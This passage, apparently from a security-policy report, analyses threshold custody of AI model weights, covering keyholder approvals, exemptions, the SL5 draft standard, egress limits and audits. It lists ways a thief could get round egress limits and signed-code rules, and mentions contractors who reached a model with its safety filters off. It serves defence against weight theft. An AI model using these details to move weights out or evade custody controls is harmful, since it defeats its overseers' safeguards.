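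Keyholders of model weights would be in a similar position. A request might describe a routine evaluation but contain the fingerprint of a program that copies the weights. If the lab's own web page supplies both the description and the fingerprint, whoever controls the page can deceive all five keyholders at once. They need separate software that matches the fingerprint to reviewed code and shows in plain words which machines will get which model.

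This adds work to each approval, and some of that work is worth keeping. A one-click approval on a shared web page is faster because it skips the check that could have stopped the Bybit theft.

### How Google made approval tolerable

Google is an encouraging case because thousands of its engineers work on production systems that use what it calls multi-party authorization. An engineer may need another person's approval to take a sensitive action, and a second engineer generally has to review new code before it runs in production.

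Google made this tolerable partly by reducing how often anyone needs direct access. Engineers make most changes through tools that check each change first and limit the damage it can do. A second person reviews the code or configuration once, and software then applies it to many machines. In emergencies, a "breakglass" procedure lets staff bypass the usual checks but records what they do for later review.

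The engineers also benefit. Google has estimated that restricting direct access to production in this way could have prevented or reduced the severity of about 13% of the outages it examined. Fewer outages mean fewer alarms at night, which gives a team a reason to accept approvals even if no insider ever tries to steal anything.

Threshold custody offers researchers no such benefit by itself. A lab could add one by combining custody with the registry and lineage records described earlier, so that researchers who follow the rules can find last month's checkpoint in seconds and see how a colleague made it. They would then use the official route because it is better than keeping a private copy.

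Google's approvers all work for Google, and software enforces its two-party authorization rule. Google's experience is therefore good evidence that such a rule can work at scale, but much weaker evidence that it would work with outside keyholders whom management can't overrule.

### When people stop reading

A person who approves the same kind of request all day will eventually approve a bad one, and attackers already exploit this. In 2022, an attacker who had obtained an Uber contractor's password repeatedly tried to log in. Each attempt sent the contractor an approval request, and the contractor eventually accepted one.

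In a 2006 review of prescribing software, van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. Many of the alerts were irrelevant, so ignoring them was often correct, and a doctor with a patient waiting is in a different position from a keyholder. But the figures show that people often override warnings when the warnings are usually unimportant.

Custody requests would be even more uniform. Suppose an insider makes one dishonest request every five years. If keyholders approved all 890 daily key deliveries by hand, they would see about 1.6 million honest requests for each dishonest one, and nobody would still be reading them after that many. With two requests a week, they would see about 520, and a careful person might still be reading each one.

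A lab can test whether its keyholders are paying attention by occasionally sending them a fake request that they should refuse. Anthropic's plans from 2024 include a similar tactic, using fake model weights as bait for intruders. If keyholders approve half of the fake requests, the lab knows it has too many requests, unclear requests or the wrong keyholders.

### Why exemptions arise

Custody visibly delays work every day, and the people it delays can get the rule changed. Its benefit is preventing theft, but nobody can see a theft that didn't happen. This difference affects a company's decision about exemptions.

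Suppose custody takes 20 minutes of each working day for each of 1,000 researchers. Over 240 days, that is 80,000 hours, or $24 million at $300 an hour. Suppose also that custody cuts the yearly risk of theft from 2% to 1%, and that a theft would cost the company $1 billion. Custody then saves the company an average of $10 million a year in theft losses but uses $24 million of researchers' time, so a manager who looks only at the company's accounts will refuse it.

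A theft may also harm people outside the company, for instance if criminals use the stolen model for cyberattacks. If that harm comes to another $5 billion, custody is worth $60 million a year to the company and outsiders combined. The company bears the whole cost of the delay but gets only a sixth of the benefit. If better tools cut the delay from 20 minutes to two, the cost falls to $2.4 million, and custody becomes worthwhile for the company alone. Reducing friction can therefore do more for security than asking managers to be more patient.

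Individual managers have further reasons to grant exemptions. A security officer who refuses one may get the blame for a late launch, while one who grants it gets thanks right away and blame only if someone later traces a theft to it. Most exemptions will never lead to a theft, so they come to seem safe.

A rule can loosen under this pressure even when no outsider opposes it. Anthropic reports that it once finished a round of model evaluations three days after its three-month limit. The extra days had allowed better tests, so it clarified the rule and doubled the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The explanation was sensible, the delay was small, and the rule concerned testing, not security. But a keyholder scheme would produce many equally sensible reasons to relax its rules.

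Exemptions are most dangerous when the people who benefit from them can also grant them. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally decide whether protections are adequate, and they also propose changes to the policy. The board must approve those changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. The board's approval is a real check, but a lab that wants custody to restrain its chief executive would have to give the keyholders power over exemptions.

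### Lowering friction and hiding it

A lab can check whether a change that speeds up approvals weakens custody by comparing how many independent people would have to cooperate to take the weights before and after the change. If the number stays the same, the lab has reduced friction without weakening custody, but a lower number means it has given up protection, even if the approval screen looks the same.

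| Change | People who must cooperate to take the weights |
|---|---|
| Keyholders approve a whole training run in advance | Still three, if nobody can export weights from the run |
| Researchers query a model without access to its file | Still three, if the tool can't export weights |
| Independent brokers release keys to approved machines | Still three, if the keyholders control the approved list |
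| One cloud account unlocks every model automatically | One administrator |
| A program approves requests for absent keyholders | Whoever controls the program |
| Permissions have no end date | Fewer as old permissions pile up |

The first three changes lower friction by moving a decision earlier or removing the need for it. They also need sound hardware and good controls around the machines. The other changes lower friction only by letting people avoid the threshold.

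An AI reviewer such as Claude would make review faster, and perhaps better, if it pointed out suspicious lines of code and a keyholder's reviewer still made the decision. But if Claude's approval counted as the second person's, whoever controls Claude would control that vote. It would also be odd to let a model approve changes to the software that guards its own weights.

Setting an end date for each exemption takes little effort and helps keep exemptions from accumulating. A lab that grants two a month and never removes any has 24 after a year and 72 after three. If each one ends after 90 days unless a keyholder renews it, the lab has at most about six at a time, plus any that have been renewed, and someone has to explain each renewal.

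Exemptions that cover a whole working channel need the closest watch because so many people use the channel. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such channel, the platforms on which outside contractors worked with Anthropic's models. The incident appears to be the April breach involving Mythos Preview mentioned earlier. A few contractors exploited a flaw to get an access key, which made the model reachable for about two weeks without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of an outside tip, and nobody took any weights. The missing protection was a filter rather than a split key, but a research cluster exempted from custody could go wrong in the same way.

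Disclosing exemptions would make them harder to forget. Anthropic already promises to track and report noteworthy departures from the protections it describes in its risk reports, and to share the unredacted reports with at least 200 employees. A lab with threshold custody could give its keyholders the full list of exemptions, including who requested each one and when it ends. A manager who wants to exempt a cluster would then have to justify it to keyholders whose careers don't depend on the next launch.

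## Which artifacts can custody realistically cover?

Threshold custody can cover every stored copy of a valuable model if keyholders personally approve only the uses that are rare and can wait. For other uses, they can approve a policy in advance and let machines release the keys. Working copies are harder to protect because their weights are already decrypted, and a thief will take whichever copy is easiest to get.

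### Sorting the copies

A lab can handle a copy of a model in one of four ways. Keyholders can approve each use, unlocking the copy once for a stated job such as a three-week evaluation. They can instead approve a policy under which attested machines get keys automatically. The lab can also rely on ordinary two-party authorization, or apply no special control. The choices in this table are judgments based on the volumes and waiting times in the earlier examples.

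| Artifact | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Archived final weights | Keyholders approve each use | They stay valuable for years, and the lab opens them a few times a year |
| Variants without safeguards | Keyholders approve each use | There are few of them, and evaluators plan their tests weeks ahead |
| Milestone checkpoints | Policy for scheduled tests, keyholders for any other use | A run may have 180 scheduled reads, but few unplanned ones |
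| Recovery checkpoints | Policy | Thousands of accelerators sit idle while a restart waits for a key |
| Live training weights | Policy for the whole run, and two-party authorization for access to the machines | The weights stay decrypted in memory, so there is no file to unlock |
| Serving replicas | Policy | A large fleet may need 890 keys a day |
| Customer adapters | Two-party authorization | They don't work without the base model but may reveal customers' data |
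| Small research models weaker than the best downloadable model | No special control | A thief could download something better |

Merged models, full fine-tunes and compressed versions need the same treatment as the model they come from, and so do backups.

This division leaves the keyholders with little work. If a lab opens its archive four times a year, loads variants without safeguards 20 times, makes 26 unplanned requests for milestones and needs 50 new or changed policies, the keyholders get 100 requests a year, or about two a week. Reviewing the software behind the policies takes longer, but the keyholders can hire people to do it.

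A file's protection should change as its use changes. A recovery checkpoint needs automatic keys only while its run lasts. When the run ends, the policy that releases those keys should expire, and the few checkpoints the lab keeps should move to the archive. The lab also has to prevent mislabeling, since a researcher in a hurry could register a milestone as a recovery checkpoint to avoid asking for approval. This is harder to do if software assigns the label based on the job that wrote the file than if researchers choose the label themselves.

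### How many people does a theft take?

A three-of-five threshold describes how hard it is to open one file, but a thief who wants a frontier model doesn't need that particular file. A better measure of a lab's protection is the smallest number of people who could together get a usable copy of any near-frontier model it holds. To find it, the lab lists all such copies, works out how many people it would take to steal each one, and picks the lowest number.

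Suppose a lab requires three people to open the archive and two to copy the weights from a serving machine, but one researcher has a copy on a cluster that she administers herself. She can take the weights alone. Raising the archive's threshold to five would not change that, nor would putting the lab's other 99 copies under custody.

This is a severe way to score a lab, and it leaves out how many people could steal a model. A lab where five people could each take a model alone is safer than one where 500 could, although both score one. Suppose each of these people has a one in 10,000 chance of becoming a thief in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one thief is then 0.05% a year with five such people and 4.9% with 500.

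If any theft requires two of the 500, the chance that at least two become thieves in the same year is about 0.12%, a fortyfold reduction. They would still have to find each other, which lowers the true risk. But people can also recruit or threaten colleagues, which raises it, and a chief executive can do so more easily than anyone else. Two people who report to the same executive may therefore provide no more protection than one.

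AI agents can inflate the count too. Someone who directs 1,000 agents is still one person, even if the agents have separate accounts and approve each other's requests.

### What an unfinished model is worth

The measure depends on which copies count as near-frontier. The released model does, but a checkpoint from shortly before the end of training may be almost as good. Suppose a model's prediction error falls by 3% each time its training compute doubles. A checkpoint saved after 90% of that compute would have an error about 0.5% higher than the finished model's, and one saved at the halfway point would have an error about 3% higher. However, a small difference in error can matter a lot on difficult tasks.

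A late checkpoint can also be more useful to a thief than its performance suggests. Labs usually shrink the weight updates toward the end of a run, which noticeably improves the model. A thief with a checkpoint from before that phase can do the remaining training themselves. A thief with several late checkpoints can average them, as Poolside did for one of its models, which takes very little compute.

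The computing needed to finish a checkpoint gives a simple measure of its value. Take the 90-day pretraining run from the earlier examples, followed by 14 days of reinforcement learning, both on 16,000 accelerators at $2 per accelerator-hour. The whole 104 days cost about $80 million. A thief who pays the same price and trains equally well would need to spend the following amounts to finish a stolen checkpoint:

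| Stolen copy | Training left | Cost to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Day 9 of pretraining | 95 days | $73 million |
| Day 45 of pretraining | 59 days | $45 million |
| Day 81 of pretraining | 23 days | $18 million |
| Finished pretrained model | 14 days | $11 million |
| Day 13 of reinforcement learning | 1 day | $0.8 million |

The lab could then set a cutoff, for example by counting a copy as near-frontier if finishing its training would cost less than a fifth as much as the whole run. That would include checkpoints from roughly the last week of pretraining and everything after it. The day-9 checkpoint would be outside the cutoff, but stealing it would still save a thief $7 million.

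These figures leave out the failed experiments, staff and data that went into the run, so they understate what the thief saves. But a thief needs suitable data, training software and thousands of accelerators to finish training a checkpoint. A rival state may have these, but a criminal gang probably doesn't, so to a gang the checkpoint is worth only what it can already do. A lab should consider both a checkpoint's present capability and the cost of finishing its training, and protect the file if either makes theft a serious enough concern.

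The European *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* relies more on present capability. It lets companies phase in protections as a model's capabilities grow, so an early checkpoint can have lighter controls than a late one. This is sensible for most runs, but it could leave an early checkpoint from an unusually large run with too little protection, since that checkpoint may be weak today and still save a thief a great deal of money.

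### A guarded archive and an open workshop

The CIA once guarded its archive well but its working copies poorly. In spring 2016, an employee stole between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data from the network where the agency developed its hacking tools, according to the redacted public version of the CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017). WikiLeaks began publishing the material as Vault 7 in March 2017. The task force called the theft the largest data loss in the agency's history.

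The developers kept their working source code in a repository called Stash and their notes in a system called Confluence. The task force concluded that WikiLeaks had the full contents of both. Final versions of the tools were in a better-protected "Gold folder". The task force believed, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks didn't have this folder, partly because WikiLeaks had published material from Stash even though the Gold folder contained newer versions that were easier to use.

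Guarding the archive evidently helped, because the newest tools probably stayed secret, but the working copies were useful enough that their exposure was still a disaster. On the development network, users shared administrator passwords, there were no effective controls on removable drives, and old data stayed available indefinitely. Exposure is even more dangerous for an AI lab, because a thief who gets one working copy has the whole model.

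There is still a good case for partial custody. It reduces the number of people who can steal a model and the time they have to do it. If a model is in service for one year and in the archive for five, custody of the archive protects the only remaining copies for four of those years. The model may be worth much less by then, but a variant that can help with weapons remains dangerous even when a newer one exists. Custody of the archive also leaves a lab with trained keyholders, working software and an inventory, which it would need to extend custody to more copies later. Building these during a crisis would be much harder.

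The opposing case is that people will mistake a well-protected archive for a well-protected lab. A board told that three of five independent keyholders must agree may not ask about the research cluster. Money and attention that go into the archive can't go into protecting easier targets. A regulator might even demand less elsewhere because of the scheme. The CIA's development network had been certified and met all of the agency's requirements at the time, but those requirements didn't include monitoring what users did.

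Partial custody is worth having if the lab reports both the archive's threshold and how many people it would take to obtain the least protected near-frontier copy. Without that second number, critics are right that partial custody isn't worth having, at least while a model is in use. The senior insiders whom custody should restrain are the people most able to get a working copy, so locking the archive gives little protection against them until the working copies are gone.

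Locking up only the variants without safeguards gives even less protection, because a thief can turn the ordinary version into one of them with some further work. Lisa Thiergart, who leads work on the SL5 Standard, pointed out in the talk *Security* that a stolen model's safety training can be removed.

### Putting all the working copies behind one wall

A different approach starts with the working copies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes what a lab would need to withstand the most capable states. It assumes an attack with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and a budget of up to $1 billion. Version 0.1, a preliminary draft from March 2026, concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. The aim is for labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Contributors include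 OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, who don't necessarily endorse all of it, according to the draft.

The standard protects secret research, "covered models", and the inputs and outputs of those models. Covered models are frontier models that pass capability thresholds the lab sets. All work on them takes place on a network with no outside connection. That network contains Weight Enclaves, which are smaller isolated areas for every system that needs direct access to the weights. Training, fine-tuning, running the model and studying its internal workings all take place in these enclaves.

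This boundary is much broader than a locked archive. It would include a covered model's live training weights, recovery checkpoints and research copies. It would exclude replicas that serve the public, because nothing on the network may be publicly accessible. Thiergart and colleagues chiefly have in mind a lab whose models do most of its AI research and are worth more for that than for sale to customers. A lab that makes its money by selling access to its best model would have to give up that business, use weaker protection for those replicas, or sell only models below its threshold for coverage.

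The threshold for deciding which models custody covers is a possible loophole. If the executives who want to release a model also decide whether it is covered, they can exempt it without breaking a rule. Keyholders should at least see the test results and be able to object.

Inside the enclaves, the standard requires dual authorization for sensitive actions, with emphasis on operations involving covered models or their keys. The lab decides which actions qualify. Thiergart and colleagues accept two ways to enforce the rule:

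- **Split knowledge**, in which cryptography prevents either person from acting alone. Threshold custody would meet this requirement.
- **An approval workflow**, which is the two-party authorization that labs already describe.

For operations on weights, at least one of the two people must be a custodian with the highest of five levels of vetting. The draft doesn't require the custodian to be independent of management, so both people could owe their jobs to the same executive. But if the rule covered every way to get at the weights, each would require two people, which is better than requiring three for the archive and one for a forgotten research copy.

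The ban on interactive coding is the rule that disrupts researchers most. They normally write a few lines of code, look at the result and write some more. Within a Weight Enclave, the lab has to test and sign every program before running it, and again after each change.

The rule stops researchers from running their own code to copy the weights. But an attacker may still be able to combine several harmless approved operations into a harmful one. Thiergart and colleagues write that current chips don't prevent this. They suggest having the chip check that operations run in an approved order, or allowing only larger programs that reviewers have verified as a whole.

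To keep research moving, the standard allows faster experiments outside the enclaves, in confined environments without direct access to the weights. A covered model inside an enclave can write the code for an experiment, which then runs outside. This works for testing a new training method on a small model, but not for research that requires looking inside the covered model. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart warned that the extreme separation of information typical of government programs would reduce AI labs' productivity too much, and the ban on interactive coding seems likely to face the same objection.

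### One enclave, one building

Each Weight Enclave must be in a single facility, and a lab may not directly connect enclaves at different sites over a network. Anything too large for the permitted outgoing traffic must travel on encrypted disks. This keeps weights off long-distance cables, but training runs across several sites need those cables.

In the earlier reinforcement learning example, new weights went out every five minutes, or 4,032 times in 14 days. Thiergart and colleagues mention daily exchanges on physical media as one speculative alternative, which would reduce the 4,032 exchanges to 14. But by the end of each day, the model at the second site would be up to 288 updates old, and Poolside discards attempts by a model more than ten adjustments old. Researchers would need a different training method, because faster physical delivery alone would not be enough.

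Sending only the changed weights doesn't solve the problem either. A compressed update for the trillion-parameter model was about 19 gigabytes. A bandwidth limit that allowed one update every five minutes would have to be about 500 megabits per second, and at that speed a thief could copy out the full 2-terabyte model in under nine hours.

Thiergart and colleagues treat training across several sites as one of the main open questions in their draft. Strong encryption devices in series might make a long-distance link safe enough, but they aren't sure the link would withstand an attack by a state. If it wouldn't, they say, training across several sites might be infeasible. They don't estimate how much money or time labs would lose as a result. A lab that can fit a whole run into one site would lose little, but one that rents capacity in many places could lose much of the benefit of that capacity.

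Threshold custody suits the disks well. The keyholders could protect each disk's key and release it only to an approved enclave at the other end, so a stolen disk would be useless. One shipment a day would take each keyholder two minutes, or 28 minutes over the two weeks.

### Slowing the exit

Unlike a split key, an egress limit protects working copies even if a thief reaches the decrypted weights, because it slows down copying them out. The table shows how long copying takes if the thief can use the entire connection.

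| Limit on outgoing data | 0.5 TB | 1 TB | 2 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 1.1 hours | 2.2 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 11 hours | 22 hours | 1.9 days |
| 10 megabits per second | 4.6 days | 9.3 days | 19 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 46 days | 93 days | 185 days |

The delay matters because it gives the lab time to notice the theft. If monitoring has a 5% chance of catching the theft on any given day, it has about a 99% chance over 93 days, but only about a 0.5% chance over 2.2 hours. Without monitoring, a slow theft succeeds anyway. The CIA didn't discover its loss for about a year, and in a year even a 1 megabit per second connection can move 3.9 terabytes.

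Anthropic reported in May 2025 that it had set preliminary limits of this kind. Its systems can block traffic when unusual network use suggests a theft of weights. The company expected to lower the limits over time until it would be very difficult for a thief to get the weights out before being noticed. It also found setting the limits useful because it had to learn what data was leaving its systems and why.

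For SL5, the limit has to be in hardware, so that it holds even if nobody detects the attack and other defenses have failed. An administrator can raise a software limit from a desk, but someone has to go into the building to replace a slow network device. The standard requires two people with the highest vetting to be present there at all times. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI, makes the related point that inspections can rely more firmly on the physical limit to how much data a cable can carry than on trust in the lab.

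### When the limit stops working

Egress limits work only if the model is much larger than the output that legitimately has to leave. Thiergart and colleagues state this assumption and call for other controls where it fails. They haven't yet set specific limits, which depend on the model's size.

Text takes little bandwidth, so the assumption is reasonable for a research enclave. At about four bytes per token, 1 megabit per second can carry about 31,000 tokens per second, enough for 31 replicas that each produce 1,000. But the fleet of 6,250 replicas in the earlier example would send out 200 megabits per second, and at that speed 2 terabytes could be transferred out in 22 hours.

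A thief who used the whole connection would block customers' answers, and someone would notice quickly. A thief who hid the theft in 1% of the traffic would need 93 days to copy the full model, but only 23 days to copy a version compressed to 0.5 terabytes. Models that produce images or video need an even looser traffic limit.

Several other things weaken the protection:

- **Updates.** A thief who already has an old version needs only the weights that have changed, as explained earlier.
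- **Several exits.** If ten sites each allow 1 megabit per second, a thief with access to all of them can take a tenth of a 2-terabyte model from each in about 19 days. The limit has to apply to the total.
- **Removable storage.** A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold 1 terabyte, and a network limit does nothing about it. The CIA report offers a useful caution here. The task force thought the Gold folder's size, several terabytes, made it harder to export, but its upper estimate for the whole theft was 34 terabytes, so size alone may not have been what saved the folder.
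- **Learning from outputs.** A competitor can train its own model on the answers of another. The answers are much smaller than the weights, and the service exists to send them out.

A lab can use less of its limit by doing more work inside the boundary. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers and sending out summaries instead of raw results. Reducing ordinary traffic also makes unusual traffic easier to spot.

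### How an outsider could check

The draft standard lets a lab's chief security officer or site security manager certify the lab's own facilities. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this provides meaningful assurance compared with government approval. Self-certification would be a poor arrangement for threshold custody, since the certifying officer usually reports to the people whom custody should restrain. An outsider can check coverage in several ways without taking a copy of the weights.

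An auditor can pick entries at random from the lab's registry, find each file and check that it is encrypted under the right key. If 1% of the entries break the rules, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Sampling is therefore good for detecting carelessness but bad for finding a single deliberate exception. If only one of 5,000 entries is wrong, the same sample has a 6% chance of including it. The auditor should therefore check every entry in the small, dangerous categories, such as variants without safeguards, and sample the rest.

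**Searching for unlisted copies.** Sampling the registry can't reveal a copy that isn't in it. In May 2025, *Security* still described weights as sometimes being on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though the speaker expected that to become rarer. An auditor can instead pick machines and storage accounts at random and ask what is on them. Even an encrypted model is conspicuously large, so the lab should be able to account for every encrypted file above, say, 100 gigabytes. Someone could avoid this check by splitting a model into smaller files, so the auditor should also check the total amount stored in each account.

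The auditor can also compare the key system's records with the list of jobs that ran a model. A job that loaded weights with neither a recorded key nor an approved transfer from another machine must have used a copy outside custody.

Two independent searches can give a rough estimate of how many copies both missed. Suppose one team finds 40 unlisted copies and another finds 30, including 20 that the first team also found. The second team found half of the first team's copies. If it also found half of all the unlisted copies, there are 60 in total. Together the teams found 50, so about ten are still missing. The estimate is too low if some copies are hard for everyone to find, as deliberately hidden copies usually are. The auditor can test for this by having someone hide a few harmless dummy models and counting how many the lab finds.

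Once or twice a year, the keyholders can run a restore drill, in which they unlock an archived model on an approved machine, check its fingerprint and erase it. This shows that they still have their shares and that the file works. The drill should also confirm that two keyholders and a cooperative administrator can't open the file without a third keyholder. A successful drill doesn't rule out another way in, such as an old backup of the key. A separate test can look for one by giving a trusted outsider the privileges of the lab's most powerful administrator and asking for proof of access to any near-frontier model. If the outsider succeeds alone, the lab's score is one, even if its diagrams show a higher number.

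A lab could publish how many exemptions are in force, how old the oldest is and how many people can use them, without naming the systems. The number of people matters because one exemption may cover a single test machine and another a research cluster with 2,000 users. The count should come from someone who doesn't run research or products. The European *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* similarly says that at large companies, the executive who monitors risks must not also be responsible for core business such as research and product development.

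Under the Code, a lab could give the details to the EU's AI Office. Companies that sign the Code must send the office a report on each model by the time they place it on the market, although the office can allow a delay of up to 15 business days for the full version. The report describes whom the security measures should stop, what they are and how they meet that goal, and includes any available reports from outside security reviews. It can be redacted only where national security law requires it. A lab with threshold custody could add its coverage table, its list of exemptions and its lowest collusion number. However, because the report is tied to a model's release, it may come months after the first valuable checkpoint, and a model that the lab keeps for its own use may never have a report.
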